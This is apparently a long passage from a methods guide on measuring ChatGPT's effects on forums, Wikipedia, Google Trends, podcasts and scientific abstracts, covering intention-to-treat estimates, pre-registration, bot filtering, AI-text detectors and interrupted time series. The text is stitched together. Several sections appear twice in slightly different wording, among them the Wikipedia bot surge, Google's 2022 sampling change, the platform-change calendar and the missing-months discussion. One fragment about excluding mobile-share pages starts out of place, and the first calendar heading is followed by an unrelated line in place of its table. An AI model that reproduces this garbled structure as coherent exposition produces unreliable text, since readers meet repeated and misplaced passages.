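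The 3% fall in the first forum is an average over members who use the chatbot and members who don't. Statisticians call the average effect of making a system available, whether or not each person used it, the *intention-to-treat effect*. The effect on the users themselves was 30%, ten times as large. One can recover it by dividing the average effect by the share who used the system:

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share who used it

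Here that is 3% ÷ 0.10 = 30%. The formula works only if the system had no effect on people who didn't use it.

A randomised experiment in an online programming course shows why researchers estimate the average effect of offering people access to AI, whether or not they use it. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) offered a random 3,581 of 5,831 students free access to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and e-mailed them about it. Only 14.2% of those students used it before an optional exam. Of the students offered access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, so the intention-to-treat effect was a fall of 4.3 percentage points.

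Comparing users with non-users would have suggested the opposite. Among students offered GPT-4, 62.4% of those who used it took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who didn't. This is probably because keener students were more willing both to try the tool and to sit a four-hour exam. Users also select themselves in other settings. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a hospital gave a random group of patients access to a chatbot before their consultation. They used it before 17.1% of visits, and younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use it.

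The programming course also shows where the formula fails. Dividing 4.3 points by 0.142 implies that exam participation fell by about 30 points among users. Since 62.4% of users took the exam, about 93% would have had to take it if GPT-4 had not been offered, which is hard to believe when only 48.4% of the comparison group did. The offer probably also discouraged some students who never opened the tool from taking the exam, perhaps by making the course seem less worthwhile. Nie and colleagues allow for this, and describe the average as the effect of advertising GPT-4. ChatGPT's launch could likewise affect people who never used it, for instance if the members who used to answer their questions left.

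Which number is right depends on the question. A forum owner who wants to know how much activity the forum lost because of ChatGPT needs the average. Someone who wants to know whether chatbots replace conversation needs the effect on people who use them, and a small average can easily mislead them.

Ibrahim and Zaki's main result, for example, rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in posts to advice forums over the first six months. If 18% of the people posting there used ChatGPT, as in the American survey of July 2023, those users could have cut their posting by up to 19%. That limit could be lower, because Reddit's members may have adopted ChatGPT sooner than other people, or higher, because the survey came after the six months and counted anyone who had ever tried the chatbot. The result is strong evidence against a large early decline in the forums overall, but much weaker evidence that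 early ChatGPT users kept posting as often as before.

### Deciding before looking

A researcher can influence the result through each of these choices, often without meaning to. The usual remedy is to decide on the groups, outcome, time window and expected direction of the effect before looking at data from after the launch.

Groups are a good example because many forums are borderline. Ibrahim and Zaki sorted 157 candidate communities into four groups before they computed any outcome. r/relationship_advice could have gone with either the informational forums or the support forums, where people want a human reply, and they chose support. A researcher who had already seen posts there fall might have been too easily persuaded that it was informational. Ibrahim and Zaki also dropped six communities, using only rules about age and activity that they applied to pre-ChatGPT data.

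The reason for choosing a time window shouldn't depend on the result. Ibrahim and Zaki compared December to May with the same months a year earlier because forum activity is seasonal. Ignoring this would have biased their comparison of advice forums with support forums by about 4%. They kept the two periods close together because communities drift further apart over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A study also shouldn't measure several outcomes and report only those that changed, a practice Zhang and colleagues avoided in their work on Reddit comments.

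Stating the expected sign in advance matters because people can explain almost any result afterwards. According to one theory that Ibrahim and Zaki discuss, people visit personal forums for recognition and shared experience, so ChatGPT should not draw them away. According to another, a machine that doesn't judge is easier to confide in, so the most personal forums should lose members first. A researcher who chooses between these theories after seeing the data could treat either a rise or a fall in posts to a grief forum as confirmation.

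Making these choices in advance does not control for confounders or older trends. The curiosity forums, for example, were a separate group from the start, but their 18.3% fall was still misleading.

The date needs particular care because choosing it from the graph can make an effect appear where there is none. If a series has no break, a test at one date with the usual 5% threshold still has a 1 in 20 chance of finding one. If a researcher ran 20 independent tests and reported the strongest result, the chance of a false finding would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring months share most of their data, so the figure for 20 consecutive months would be lower, but still well above 5%. Choosing the date where the graph seems to bend carries the same risk, because it involves comparing many dates by eye.

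Almost any bend in a graph falls near an AI release, so it is also easy to explain whichever date a search picks out. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023 and AI Overviews in May 2024, with many smaller releases in between. A researcher with no date in mind can still search for a break if the test uses a stricter threshold to account for the search. It is better to pick the date using some of the communities and then test it on the rest.

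It also left out any page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, since such extreme shares suggest bots.

Bots that pass as people are harder to find. In May 2025 Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, recorded 9% more page views it classified as human across its sites than a year earlier. Views from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion, seemingly from 300 million devices, more than Brazil has people. *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), the engineers' public work log on Wikimedia Phabricator, shows how they traced the surge to bots.

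Wikimedia's filter classed any visitor with fewer than ten page views as human before applying its other tests. The bots presented themselves as many different browsers, so each apparent visitor loaded only a few pages. But they also followed every link, including links to "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article. The engineers looked for internet addresses that showed this pattern. In an early test on a limited area, removing those addresses cut apparent human traffic by 3% to 4% on an ordinary day in April and by about 85% on a peak day in May. They refined the filter, put it into use and recalculated the figures for recent months.

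After the correction, the data showed a decline instead of growth. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views were down roughly 8% from a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center.

Even that figure may compare years that were filtered differently. Wikimedia normally deletes its detailed logs after 90 days, and the engineers needed a special extension to correct the spring of 2025, so they presumably couldn't run the new filter on 2024. If the final filter removes 3.5% of ordinary traffic that the old one would have kept, then the published fall of 8% would be only 4.7% with the same filter in both years (0.92 ÷ 0.965 = 0.953). The real adjustment could be smaller, because the engineers went on to reduce the number of people whom the filter mistook for bots. Human readership still seems likely to have fallen, but the size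 of the fall is uncertain.

Wikimedia had already faced this problem in 2020. On 29 April, it introduced new bot detection and began labelling some views "automated" that it would previously have counted as human. To keep its headline figures comparable with earlier years, it kept adding the human and automated views together until the end of the 2020–21 financial year, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

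On 18 July Google changed how it sampled searches, and four days later Myburgh downloaded the same data again. For each year from 2019 to 2021, the old and new figures had a median correlation of about 0.96. For the first months of 2022 it was only 0.262, and the new figures were mostly higher.

Google had applied the new method to all data from 1 January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's launch. Many studies would include those months in their baseline. Suppose searches for a term never change, but the new method raises the reported figures by 10% from January 2022. A straight line fitted to the two years before the launch will slope upwards. If a researcher extends it through the following year, the reported figures will average 5% below the line, and ChatGPT will seem to have reduced searches by 5%.

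Djorno and colleagues recommend combining related terms, smoothing the result and removing its long-term trend. In their forecasts of American flu hospitalisations, adding raw Trends data made the predictions worse, while the processed data improved accuracy by 58%. In a causal study, however, removing the trend may also remove the effect being studied if AI is slowly changing what people search for.

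### A calendar of platform changes

It helps to list the known changes to a platform before looking at its data, because a researcher who looks for an explanation after seeing a bend in the graph will nearly always find one. These are some of the events that matter most for studies of ChatGPT.

A study of Wikipedia's editors would need separate evidence that fewer visits led to fewer edits.

### Missing months and changing members

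Archives often have gaps, and treating a gap as a zero can badly distort an estimate. The Reddit archive that Ibrahim and Zaki used lacks two months of posts from r/CasualUK, so they dropped that community from any comparison that needed those months. Suppose they had recorded one missing month as zero for an advice forum that normally gets 5,000 posts a month. They measured posts as log(1 + posts), so the zero would count as a fall of 8.5 log points. Averaged over six months and 26 advice forums, that fall would lower their estimate by 0.055 log points, or about 5%, enough to cancel the 5.1% rise they found.

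Deleted posts are harder to deal with. Anyone who collects old posts from a website today gets only those that survive, and older posts have had longer to disappear. This can make a forum seem to have grown. La Cava and colleagues mention that Reddit's moderators brought in new rules on AI-generated content soon after ChatGPT's release, so deletion habits may also have changed just when any effect of ChatGPT would have begun to appear.

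## Checking that the data measure the same thing throughout

A researcher can choose the groups, outcome and date in advance and still get a false result if what the data measure changes partway through. A statistical model alone can't detect this, because a new transcription program and a new habit of speech can produce exactly the same jump. These checks therefore come before any modelling, and most involve finding out how the data were produced.

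### Why "um" became more common in 2020

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, asked whether people had begun to say aloud the words that ChatGPT uses especially often. In YouTube's transcripts, they noticed that "um" became unnaturally frequent from around May 2020. They thought it more likely that YouTube had switched to a transcription model that writes down every "um" than that speakers had become more hesitant. Someone who overlooked that possibility could easily have attributed the increase to the pandemic, which had just moved many conversations on to video calls.

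A similar switch in early 2023 could have ruined a study of ChatGPT, since a newer model might also be better at recognising uncommon words such as "delve". Yakura and colleagues therefore transcribed the 931,450 episodes in their podcast study themselves instead of using ready-made transcripts. They used one version of the speech recognition program Whisper with the same settings for every episode. Whisper gets about 5% of words wrong on standard English recordings, but it makes the same kinds of mistakes with a 2018 episode as with a 2024 one, so its errors shouldn't create a jump at ChatGPT's launch.

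This assumes that the recordings stayed similar. If podcasters bought better microphones, the same transcription program would have made fewer mistakes in later episodes. That change would probably be gradual and affect most words, so it is a smaller worry than a new transcription model.

### Which Wikipedia readers are human?

Researchers who don't have the raw material must rely on counts that a company or foundation produces. Some problems with these counts are easy to spot. When Pew Research Center (2026) analysed Wikipedia's page views, it left out the article on Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had used it as an example query, which inflated its views. It also left out pages that got less than 5% or more than 95% of their views from mobile devices, since such shares suggest bots.

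Bots that pass as people are harder to find. In May 2025 Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, recorded 9% more human page views than a year earlier. Views from Brazil had risen from 275 million to 1.5 billion, and they seemed to come from 300 million devices, more than Brazil's population. *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), in Wikimedia's public work log, Phabricator, shows how engineers traced the surge to bots.

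Wikimedia's filter classed any visitor with fewer than ten page views as human before it applied its other tests. The bots presented themselves as many different browsers, so each apparent visitor loaded only a few pages. But they followed every link they found, including those to "diff" pages, which compare two versions of an article. Wikimedia's engineers looked for internet addresses that showed this pattern. In an early test on a limited area, removing those addresses cut apparent human traffic by 3% to 4% on an ordinary day in April and by about 85% on a peak day in May. They then deployed a refined filter and began recalculating the figures for recent months.

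The corrected data showed a decline instead of growth. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in its October 2025 post *New User Trends on Wikipedia* that human page views were down roughly 8% from a year earlier.

Even that figure may not compare like with like. Wikimedia normally deletes its detailed logs after 90 days, and the engineers needed a special extension to correct the figures from May 2025, so they presumably couldn't run the new filter on data from 2024. If the final filter removes 3.5% of ordinary traffic that the old one would have kept, an 8% fall in the published figures corresponds to a like-for-like fall of only 4.7% (0.92 ÷ 0.965 = 0.953). The real adjustment could be smaller, because the engineers later reduced the number of people the filter mistook for bots. A decline in human readership still seems likely, but its size is less certain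 than the published figure suggests.

Wikimedia had already faced this problem in 2020. On 29 April, it introduced new bot detection and began to classify as "automated" some views that it would previously have counted as human. To keep its headline figures comparable with earlier years, it decided to combine human and automated views until the end of the 2020–21 financial year, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

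That solution keeps the definition constant but still counts bots. A long-running series from Movement Insights, a Wikimedia analytics team, excludes only the views that Wikimedia classes as coming from web crawlers. It rises from 16.8 billion views a month in the year to June 2022 to 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024. More bots could account for this growth, since Wikimedia estimated in July 2025 that bots produced 35% of its page views. The rise therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia lost no readers to ChatGPT.

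### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends charts the relative frequency of searches for a term since 2004, not the number of searches. According to Google's FAQ, it takes a sample of searches, divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results from 0 to 100.

Dividing by total searches can make AI appear to have changed how often people search for a topic when it hasn't. Suppose people make a million Google searches a day, 10,000 of them for recipes. If 100,000 of the other searches move to ChatGPT, the recipe share rises from 1% to 1.11%. The graph then shows an 11% increase in interest in recipes, although the number of recipe searches is the same. Google does at least exclude the background searches that its own AI features run.

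The Google Trends website also rescales its data for every request, so the same month might score 80 in one download and 40 in another that includes a higher peak. Researchers therefore can't simply join separate downloads end to end. In July 2025, Google announced a test version of an API that keeps the scale consistent between requests (Google, 2025).

The sample also changes daily. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) found correlations as low as 0.496 between samples of the same query. Averaging several downloads helps, but only if they are from different days. Google stores each result until midnight and returns it to anyone who repeats the query, according to Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*.

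Google also shows a zero when too few people search for a term. Djorno and colleagues collected flu-related series in which the number of zeros rose by 40% at the start of 2024 and stayed high. They suspect a change in Google's algorithm. A researcher who read the zeros as a lack of interest would see a sudden drop just as AI use was growing.

Google has announced other changes of method, in 2011, 2016 and 2022. In *Infodemiologists Beware*, Myburgh (2022) measured the effect of a 2022 change. Myburgh had downloaded data on 421 topics in 30 countries that June for another project, using Google Health Trends, a related service with restricted access. Google changed how it sampled searches on 18 July, and Myburgh downloaded the same data again four days later. The old and new figures had a median correlation of about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but only 0.262 for the first months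 of 2022, and the new figures for those months were mostly higher.

Google applied the new method to all data from 1 January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT's launch. A study of ChatGPT would naturally include those months in its baseline. Suppose searches for a term never change, but the new method raises the figures by 10% from that January. A straight line fitted to the two years of data before the launch will slope upwards. If a researcher extends it through the following year, the actual figures will average 5% below the line, and ChatGPT will seem to have reduced searches by 5%.

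Djorno and colleagues recommend combining related terms, smoothing the result and removing its long-term trend. In their forecasts of American flu hospitalisations, adding raw Trends data made the predictions worse than using none, while adding the cleaned data improved national accuracy by 58%. But in a causal study, removing the trend may also remove the effect if AI is slowly changing what people search for.

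### A calendar of platform changes

It helps to list the known changes to a platform before looking at its data. These events matter for many studies of ChatGPT.

| Date | Event | Series it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Elon Musk buys Twitter | Who posts on Twitter, and which posts stay up |
| First half of 2023 | Twitter ends free access to its data | Research collections, which may shrink or stop |
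| June 2023 | Reddit communities protest against new data prices | Posts and comments on Reddit, for about three months |
| June 2023 | Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators go on strike | Deleted and closed questions, and so the number that remain |
| February 2024 | Google signs its licensing deal with Reddit | Visits to Reddit from Google, and possibly posts |
| May 2024 | Google makes AI Overviews the default in the United States | Visits from Google to many websites, and comments on Reddit |

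The sale of Twitter is a particular problem because it came a month before ChatGPT's release. A before-and-after study of Twitter can hardly separate their effects, and comparing Twitter with another site doesn't help, since the sale affected Twitter most. Comparing topics within Twitter might work if the sale affected them all equally.

The Stack Overflow strike was arguably a consequence of ChatGPT, since moderators were protesting partly over how the company wanted them to treat AI-written answers. Researchers should treat the strike as a confounder if they are studying whether programmers ask a chatbot instead of each other, but not if they are studying ChatGPT's total effect on the site.

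Exact dates can also rule out explanations. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, the ratio of posts in Reddit's advice forums to posts in its hobby forums reached a second peak in early 2024, about 43% above its level before ChatGPT. The peak came after Google's deal with Reddit but before AI Overviews became the default, so AI Overviews are unlikely to have caused it. The deal might have, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

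An event may also affect one measure of a site but not another. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper found that AI Overviews cut visits to Wikipedia from search by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. A study of Wikipedia's editors would need separate evidence that fewer visits led to fewer edits.

### Missing months and changing members

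Archives often have gaps, and treating a gap as a zero can badly bias an estimate. The Reddit archive that Ibrahim and Zaki used lacks two months of posts from r/CasualUK, so they dropped that community from any comparison that needed those months. Suppose they had entered a single false zero, after the launch, for an advice forum that normally gets 5,000 posts a month. They measured posts as log(1 + posts), so the zero would count as a fall of 8.5 log points. Averaged over six months and 26 advice forums, it would lower their estimate by 0.055 log points, or about 5%, which is enough to cancel the 5.1% rise they found.

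Deleted posts are harder to deal with. Anyone who collects old posts from a website today gets only those that survive, and older posts have had longer to disappear, which can make a forum seem to have grown. Deletion habits may also have changed just when a study would look for AI's effect, because Reddit's moderators brought in new rules soon after ChatGPT's release, as La Cava and colleagues mention. One remedy is to use an archive that copied posts as they appeared. Another is to count, for every month of the study, only posts that were still up after a fixed time, such as 30 days.

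Podcasts have a similar problem. Yakura and colleagues chose episodes from an April 2026 catalogue of about 4.4 million shows, so shows removed before then could not enter the sample. They sampled within each calendar quarter to prevent the recent, busier years from dominating. They also kept only unscripted conversation, by requiring at least two speakers and training a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech. Without that filter, hosts reading AI-written scripts aloud could have made it look as if people had adopted the chatbot's vocabulary.

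The mix of shows can change even if the number of episodes stays the same. In an earlier collection, 41% of science and technology episodes passed a test for real dialogue, but only 16% of religious ones did. A change in the mix of subjects would probably change average word use, much as a growing share of fiction may have done in Google Books. Analysing subjects separately, as Yakura and colleagues do, removes much of this problem.

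Changes in a forum's membership can mislead in the same way. If people with quick questions leave for ChatGPT, the average post gets longer even though the people who stay write as they did before. Following the same accounts over time would reveal this. Ibrahim and Zaki decided against it to protect users' privacy, because their sample included forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse.

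### Posts that nobody wrote

Since late 2022, any count of posts may include some that no person wrote. Ibrahim and Zaki and La Cava and colleagues both looked for them with Fast-DetectGPT, an AI-text detector that scores how predictable a text is to a small language model. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability for every possible next word. The detector then compares the words that actually appear with what the model would expect on average:

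score = (log-probability of the actual words − expected log-probability) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a text's expected total is −300, with a standard deviation of 20. If the actual words total −280, they are more predictable than expected and the text scores +1. If they total −320, it scores −1. Machine-written text tends to score higher, because language models usually generate words to which other language models also assign high probability.

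To see how well this works on Reddit, Ibrahim and Zaki took 300 real posts from before ChatGPT and had four language models write a matching post for each. The detector scored a random machine-written post above a random human one 96.6% of the time for GPT-4o and 87.5% of the time for GLM-5.2, a model from 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. Comments were much harder to classify, with 79.4% for GPT-4o and between 55% and 66% for the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better on comments but reached only 69.8% for GLM-5.2. If newer models are generally harder to detect, machine-written text could seem to level off while it was still spreading.

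Detectors also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which found that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language often use common words and phrases, which are easy for a language model to predict.

Such errors matter much less when measuring a change in a group's average than when judging a single post. Suppose a detector flags 90% of machine-written posts and 5% of human ones. If machines wrote 20 of a forum's 1,000 posts, the detector will flag 18 of those and 49 human posts. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged posts are human, and the share flagged is 6.7% when the true machine-written share is 2%. If the true share then rises to 5%, the detector flags 9.25% of posts, an increase of 2.55 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.85,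 the difference between the 90% and 5% flagging rates, gives exactly the true increase of 3 points.

The false alarms cancel out only if their rate stays the same. If more non-native speakers join the forum, the flagged share will rise even if nobody uses AI. A comparison group helps when its membership changes in the same way. Ibrahim and Zaki use one, and they average the raw scores so they don't have to label any posts.

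La Cava and colleagues labeled individual comments as AI-generated when the estimated probability was at least 99%. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled their estimate of the amount of AI text. Their figures are therefore better for comparing communities than for judging how much AI text Reddit contains.

Some of their detections on r/teenagers also date from before ChatGPT. They read these comments, which were repetitive and often lacked punctuation, and attributed them to older text generators. But repetitive human spam is predictable too, so the 8.5% peak they found there in February 2023 may include false alarms. They date the first measurable rise across Reddit to November 2022, but ChatGPT was available only on the last day of that month, so it can explain little of that rise. Running the detector on several years of older text would show how large a rise it reports when there is hardly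 any AI text to find.

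## One series before and after: interrupted time series

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day, so researchers often have no unaffected group to compare against. An interrupted time series instead projects the affected series' earlier trend forward and uses that as the comparison.

### The segmented regression

The usual model is a straight line whose height and slope can both change at the launch:

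Y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·D_t + b3·(t − T0)·D_t + e_t

Y_t is the outcome in week t, and T0 is the week of the launch. D_t is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b0 | The level at the start of the data |
| b1 | The change per week before the launch, or pre-existing trend |
| b2 | The jump at the launch |
| b3 | The change in the weekly slope after the launch |
| e_t | Whatever the fitted lines don't explain in week t |

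After the launch, the counterfactual is the pre-launch line extended forward, b0 + b1·t. The estimated effect is the sum of the remaining terms, b2 + b3·(t − T0). Suppose ChatGPT immediately cut a site's weekly posts by 5,000, and the cut grew by 442 each week. After 26 weeks, the site would have about 16,500 fewer posts a week than the pre-launch line predicts.

The model counts time from the launch in the b3 term so that b2 measures the gap at the launch. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini's widely used 2016 tutorial, *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, originally multiplied b3 by t instead of t − T0. Their 2020 corrigendum warns that this could lead people to misread the results. Both versions give the same lines, but in the older one b2 is the gap between the lines at the start of the data. If the data for the site above began 360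 weeks before the launch, b2 would be about +154,000, and a careless reader would think that ChatGPT had caused a huge increase in posts.

The tutorial advises researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or both. The slow adoption of ChatGPT is a good reason to include a change of slope.

### Stack Overflow's weekly posts

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that weekly questions and answers on Stack Overflow fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022, a decline of roughly 7,000 a year. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, they had fallen to about 40,000.

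The raw fall is 20,000 posts, or 33%. But the old trend would have removed 3,500 posts in those six months anyway, so the counterfactual is 56,500. The gap between that and the actual figure is 16,500 posts, or 29%. (The paper equates the drop with more than five years of the earlier decline, but at 7,000 posts a year, 20,000 posts is just under three years' worth.)

The answer depends on how fast posting was declining when ChatGPT arrived, and a seven-year average may not estimate that rate well.

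| Assumed trend at the launch | Posts expected after six months | Shortfall | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 60,000 | 20,000 | −33% |
| −7,000 a year | 56,500 | 16,500 | −29% |
| −14,000 a year | 53,000 | 13,000 | −25% |
| −20,000 a year | 50,000 | 10,000 | −20% |
| −40,000 a year | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

The old trend could explain the whole drop only if the decline had become almost six times as fast just as ChatGPT came out. That seems very unlikely, so something new probably happened to Stack Overflow that winter. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate would drop to 25% if the old decline had merely doubled in speed. The projection also cannot rule out another cause, such as a collapse in programmer hiring that winter, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues base their main estimate, also a fall of 25%, on comparison sites.

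### Straight lines, curves and the length of the past

A straight-line trend of 7,000 fewer weekly posts each year would have taken Stack Overflow to zero in 2031. A constant percentage decline is more plausible, and going from 110,000 to 60,000 weekly posts in seven years is a fall of 8.3% a year. The choice of trend hardly matters for the first six months. The percentage trend predicts about 57,500 weekly posts, which gives an estimated effect of 30%, compared with 29% for the straight line. By May 2024, when the site had about 30,000 weekly posts, the estimates are 43% with the percentage trend and 39% with the straight line.

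More flexible curves diverge much faster. Suppose a researcher notices that the decline was speeding up by 3,000 posts a year each year and builds this into the projection. This adjustment lowers the expected number of posts by only 375 after six months, but by 37,500 after five years. A curve may fit the past better than a line but forecast worse, because the effect of any error in its bend grows with the square of time.

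Projections are therefore most reliable soon after a launch, when a slowly adopted product has had the least effect. No statistical method solves this problem, so a researcher can only report the estimate under several reasonable trends and check whether the conclusion changes.

A longer history gives a more precise trend, but Lopez Bernal and colleagues caution that old data may reflect conditions that no longer apply. Their worked example shows how much an estimate can depend on the trend. They use 59 months of hospital admissions to estimate that Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places cut admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies by 11%. But total admissions in their data were only 5.5% lower in 2005 than in 2004. Much of the estimated effect comes from assuming that admissions would have kept rising without the ban. If they had been about to level off anyway,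 the true effect would be roughly half as large.

Where the launch falls in the data also matters. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated series of 10 to 100 time points. Effects had to be larger to be detected reliably when the series was short or when the event came well before or after the midpoint. A study with five years of data before ChatGPT and three months after it is therefore less able to detect an effect than its total length suggests.

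### Christmas and neighbouring weeks

ChatGPT came out less than four weeks before Christmas, when many forums go quiet. Suppose a forum gets a constant number of posts per day, except in the two weeks around Christmas, when it gets 30% fewer. A researcher takes one year of data on each side of the launch and fits the model above. Those two weeks fall near the beginning of both years, so both fitted lines start too low and slope upwards. The first line therefore ends too high at the launch, where the second starts too low, and the model estimates an immediate fall of almost 6%.

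The usual remedy is to add a term for each calendar month, so that the model compares December with other Decembers. This needs several years of data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues include month terms when they study individual programming languages, but they focus on January 2022 to May 2023. The only December in that period comes after the launch, so those months alone can't show how quiet December usually is. Having a single year of earlier data also makes seasonal change hard to separate from the trend, because a decline between January and November could be either. The paper does report that its findings hold for other time windows.

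Seasons are one reason that neighbouring weeks resemble each other, a pattern that statisticians call autocorrelation. Even without seasons, a busy week tends to follow a busy week, perhaps because a popular new programming tool keeps people asking questions for a month. Each week then adds less new information than the model assumes. If the correlation between one week's error and the next is ρ, then for estimating an average, n weeks are worth roughly

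n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

independent weeks. With a correlation of 0.5, a year of 52 weeks is worth about 17. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average would contain the true value only about 74% of the time, so chance movements would often look like effects.

Researchers can correct for correlation between weeks in several ways. The Newey–West method keeps the fitted lines and recalculates the uncertainty around them to allow for the correlation. The Prais–Winsten method estimates the correlation, subtracts that fraction of the previous week's value from each week's, and refits the lines. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) compared these and a third approach in 20 simulated scenarios and favoured Prais–Winsten. Any of these methods is better than ignoring the correlation, but none can correct a bad counterfactual.

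### Excess words in medical abstracts

Some breaks are so large that these difficulties hardly matter. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. Its approach comes from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

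For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it and used the shares from 2021 and 2022 to project the share for 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word appeared in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2021 and 12 in 2022, the expected figure for 2024 is 16. If a word was becoming rarer, the expected figure is its 2022 level, which makes any later rise look smaller. Two years is very little data for estimating a trend, so this would be a poor method for detecting a subtle change.

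"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points above the projection. In total, 454 words passed the threshold for unusual growth in 2024.

Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023 to see how often vocabulary changes this much. Individual words had risen just as steeply before. In 2017 "zika" was 40 times as common as expected, a larger ratio than that of "delves". But only 190 words passed the threshold in 2021, when the pandemic's effect on medical writing was greatest, compared with 454 in 2024. The pandemic brought in terms for what people were studying, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were matters of style, and two-thirds of these were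 verbs. A new disease can make a few hundred nouns more common, but it doesn't explain why doctors would start using verbs such as "showcasing" to describe their findings.

They then used these words to estimate how many abstracts authors had processed with a language model. They counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a chosen set and subtracted the expected number. The excess was 13.6% of all abstracts for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4% for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They took the average, 13.5%, as the minimum share of abstracts processed this way. For comparison, the excess for four words for Covid and its virus was 6.9% in 2021.

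The true share could be much higher because AI-assisted abstracts don't always contain a marker word, and some would have contained one anyway. If 30% of abstracts went through a chatbot, and 75% of these contain a marker word compared with 30% of the others, the excess is 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.30), or 13.5%. Kobak and colleagues think the real figure may well be above 30%, since their minimum estimate was 41% for computational papers from China, where authors perhaps did less to disguise the chatbot's style.

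Two things could make 13.5% too high. Kobak and colleagues picked the words partly because their use had risen, so the sets will include some that became fashionable by chance. This is probably a small problem, given that no word's share of abstracts exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. A more serious problem is that some scientists may have imitated AI's wording without using AI to write their abstracts. Kobak and colleagues can't distinguish this from direct use, although they expect its effect to be much smaller and slower.

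### How large a break has to be

A projection is convincing when the break is much larger than any plausible error in the projection. If Kobak and colleagues had underestimated the expected frequency of "delves" by a factor of five, the word would still be almost six times as common as expected. On Stack Overflow, an error of 3,500 posts a year in the old trend shifts the six-month projection by 1,750 posts, or about 3%. That makes little difference to an estimated fall of 29%, but it could make a 3% fall appear when there was none. More data from after the launch wouldn't help, because the error in the projection also grows over time.

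A sudden change narrows the list of possible causes. If a word becomes 28 times as common within two years, the cause must have appeared or spread quickly, which rules out slow changes such as the growing number of scientists who write in a second language. But a decline that steepens gently over three years could have dozens of causes, and several of them probably contributed.

A causal claim is also easier to test if AI should affect some parts of the data more than others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a version of the segmented regression to posts about 69 programming languages on Stack Overflow. Posting generally declined more for languages with more code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work (correlation −0.45). ChatGPT was presumably best at those languages. Posts about CUDA, a tool for running AI programs on graphics cards, seem to have increased, if anything.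 A general loss of interest in the site wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, though popular languages might also have had more beginners, who could have left for other reasons.

### Changes that began before ChatGPT

With a long enough series, researchers can estimate the date of the break from the data and check whether AI existed by then. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, did this with 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 from CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. For each measure of style, they fitted one straight line before a break and another after it, and looked for the break year that gave the best fit.

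The share of long words showed an upward break in 2021, and average word length showed one in 2022. Authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the first papers they could have written with it appeared at the 2024 conference. Someone who compared only the papers before and after 2024 would have attributed the whole change to AI.

The estimated change in the papers' reading ease depends heavily on the choice of baseline. This score, which falls as sentences and words get longer, declined by only 2.9 points between 1982 and 2020, to 32.3, and then dropped to 28.3 in 2023 and 18.6 in 2026. Extending the slow decline of 1982 to 2020 gives an expected score of 31.8 for 2026, so the papers are 13 points harder to read than expected. Extending the steeper decline of 2021 to 2023 gives an expected score of 24.4, a gap of only 6 points.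 Neither baseline uses papers from the ChatGPT period, yet the first makes the effect more than twice as large as the second.

Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models accelerated the change but did not start it. That fits the dates, but an early break doesn't mean AI's contribution was small. Average word length rose from 5.3 letters in 2020 to 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026, so most of the increase came after authors had access to chatbots. Both the first break and the later increase also have other possible explanations. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the year of the first break, and the number of papers almost doubled between 2023 and 2026, which must have brought in many new authors.

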